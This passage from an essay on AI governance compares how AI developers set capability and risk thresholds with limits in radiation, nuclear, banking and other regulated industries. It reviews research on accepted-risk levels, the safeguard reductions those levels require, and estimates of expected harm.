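Most of the older thresholds are limits, while capability thresholds are mostly triggers for safeguards. A company has less reason to fight over the level of a trigger and more reason to weaken the safeguards it requires, so pressure to loosen should show up mainly in the safeguards, where Anthropic made its largest change in February 2026. Lateness also does more harm with a trigger than with a limit, because safeguards take time to build.

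AI developers also have no dose-response data, so their first numbers are even more likely to follow current practice. The lack of data also makes it less certain that new evidence will tighten a limit. When physicists revised their estimates of the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the radiation committee could recalculate the risk per rem and then argue about the limit. A new evaluation of an AI model may show that the model is more capable, but nobody can convert that result into expected deaths with any confidence.

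The older data came from harms that societies survived. Collman, Rogero and Brewer stress in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that even a collapsed bridge does limited damage, while leading AI developers themselves discuss human extinction. If the worst scenarios are possible, a tendency to tighten limits after a disaster offers little reassurance.

Developers also write and enforce their own thresholds, as The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) notes of all three leading companies. The closest older parallel is the workplace chemical committee, which had company consultants, but a company could not amend that committee's list by itself. Self-written rules weaken the prediction that numbers will last and strengthen the predictions about loosening and about the test procedure. Without a common rule to negotiate, rivals bargain by writing conditions about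 each other into their own policies.

Finally, AI changes within months, so companies have to revise their thresholds often, and a number in a law goes out of date sooner than a radiation limit would. This speed also strengthens the prediction about late triggers, because a study that takes a year may describe a model nobody uses any more.

The baseline for measuring AI risk also moves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts mature industries, which mostly judge a system against a stable baseline, with AI developers, who measure added risk against various baselines of their own choosing. Comparing each model with the last can lead to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also raises this danger.

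### Starting from an acceptable risk

Several researchers have studied older industries to find a better way to choose thresholds. Özcan, at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, companies have to show that their products are safe enough, and outside inspectors check them repeatedly. In AI, private companies do most of this themselves, and Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* describes both the thresholds and the responses as loosely defined.

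The contrast in oversight is accurate and important, but the agencies' numbers aren't necessarily well founded, because regulators often took them from professional committees or current practice. These four industries also have good reputations for safety, and including banking might have made the comparison less favorable to governments.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how other industries use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many such schemes, plants whose risk falls between the two limits must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

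Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds indirectly. A company would first state the risk it accepts, then model how an AI system could lead to harm, and then work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. It would base its daily decisions on that level, since testers can measure capability more reliably than risk.

If a company states an acceptable number of expected deaths, it can apply the same figure to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Capability thresholds chosen separately may allow much more risk in one area than in another. Stating the figure in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. Deriving thresholds from the figure could even relax some of them, because companies seem to focus on whether a model could cause harm and neglect how likely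 the harm is.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, add a second threshold, for the safeguards. Their framework, from the organization SaferAI, pairs each measure of risk with a measure of control. Suppose society accepts a 1 percent yearly chance that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. If experts estimate that a model with a certain hacking score would create a 5 percent chance without safeguards, the safeguards have to remove at least 80 percent of the risk. If a better model would create a 20 percent chance, they have to remove 95 percent. In general,

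required reduction = 1 − (accepted risk / risk without safeguards).

Any two of the capability threshold, the safeguards and the accepted level of risk determine the third. A company that publishes a capability threshold and a set of safeguards has therefore accepted some level of risk, even if it never calculates it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should choose the accepted level through a democratic process, and that companies should state their own until regulators do.

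Collman and colleagues go further in a paper from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series that presents the authors' own views. They read five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards or set up a process for estimating probabilities. They also object that companies treat test results as an upper limit on what a model can do. A test shows only the minimum, because a better prompt or further training may reveal more. Collman and colleagues conclude that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence.

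They are right that the probabilities are missing and that a rough published number would give critics something definite to dispute. But they somewhat idealize mature industries, since the 8 percent capital ratio came with no published estimate of how often a bank would fail. They also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, so a better risk estimate would probably not change their minds about whether companies should continue.

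### Are risk estimates good enough?

Developers reply that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues largely agree, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They add that a strict risk threshold could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, much as banks had reason to produce low risk weights. The experts in the OECD's survey did not want to rely on training computation alone, but their reluctance does not make the more direct measures more reliable.

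Uncertainty is a good reason to avoid an automatic rule based on an estimate, but a weaker reason to publish no estimate, because capability tests are uncertain too. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high.

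Anterola and colleagues tried to overcome this problem in July 2026 by translating companies' thresholds into expected harm. Their calculation resembles the one for an uplift trial's pass mark, but it adds up the harm from many types of attack and adjusts for how widely people can use the model. A model that only approved customers can use would score lower than one whose weights anyone can download.

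An attack often has several stages that must all succeed, so a little help at each can matter a lot. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If a model raises the success rate of each stage to 60 percent, the whole attack succeeds almost 8 percent of the time, about two and a half times as often.

The method works best for cyberattacks, which already happen often enough to count, but even there the uncertainty is large. The researchers start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident, so it can only be loosely compared with annual totals. An extra $1 billion a year would be 0.2 percent of the central estimate,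 which is too little to detect, so a regulator could set such a threshold but could not check it against the overall damage afterwards. The researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves, for illustration.

For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. For automated AI research, they proposed a threshold based on the pace of AI progress instead of estimating harm, and they think this threshold is compatible with all three leading companies' wording. Outsiders could measure that pace more easily than expected harm, but measuring it does not show how much acceleration would be dangerous.
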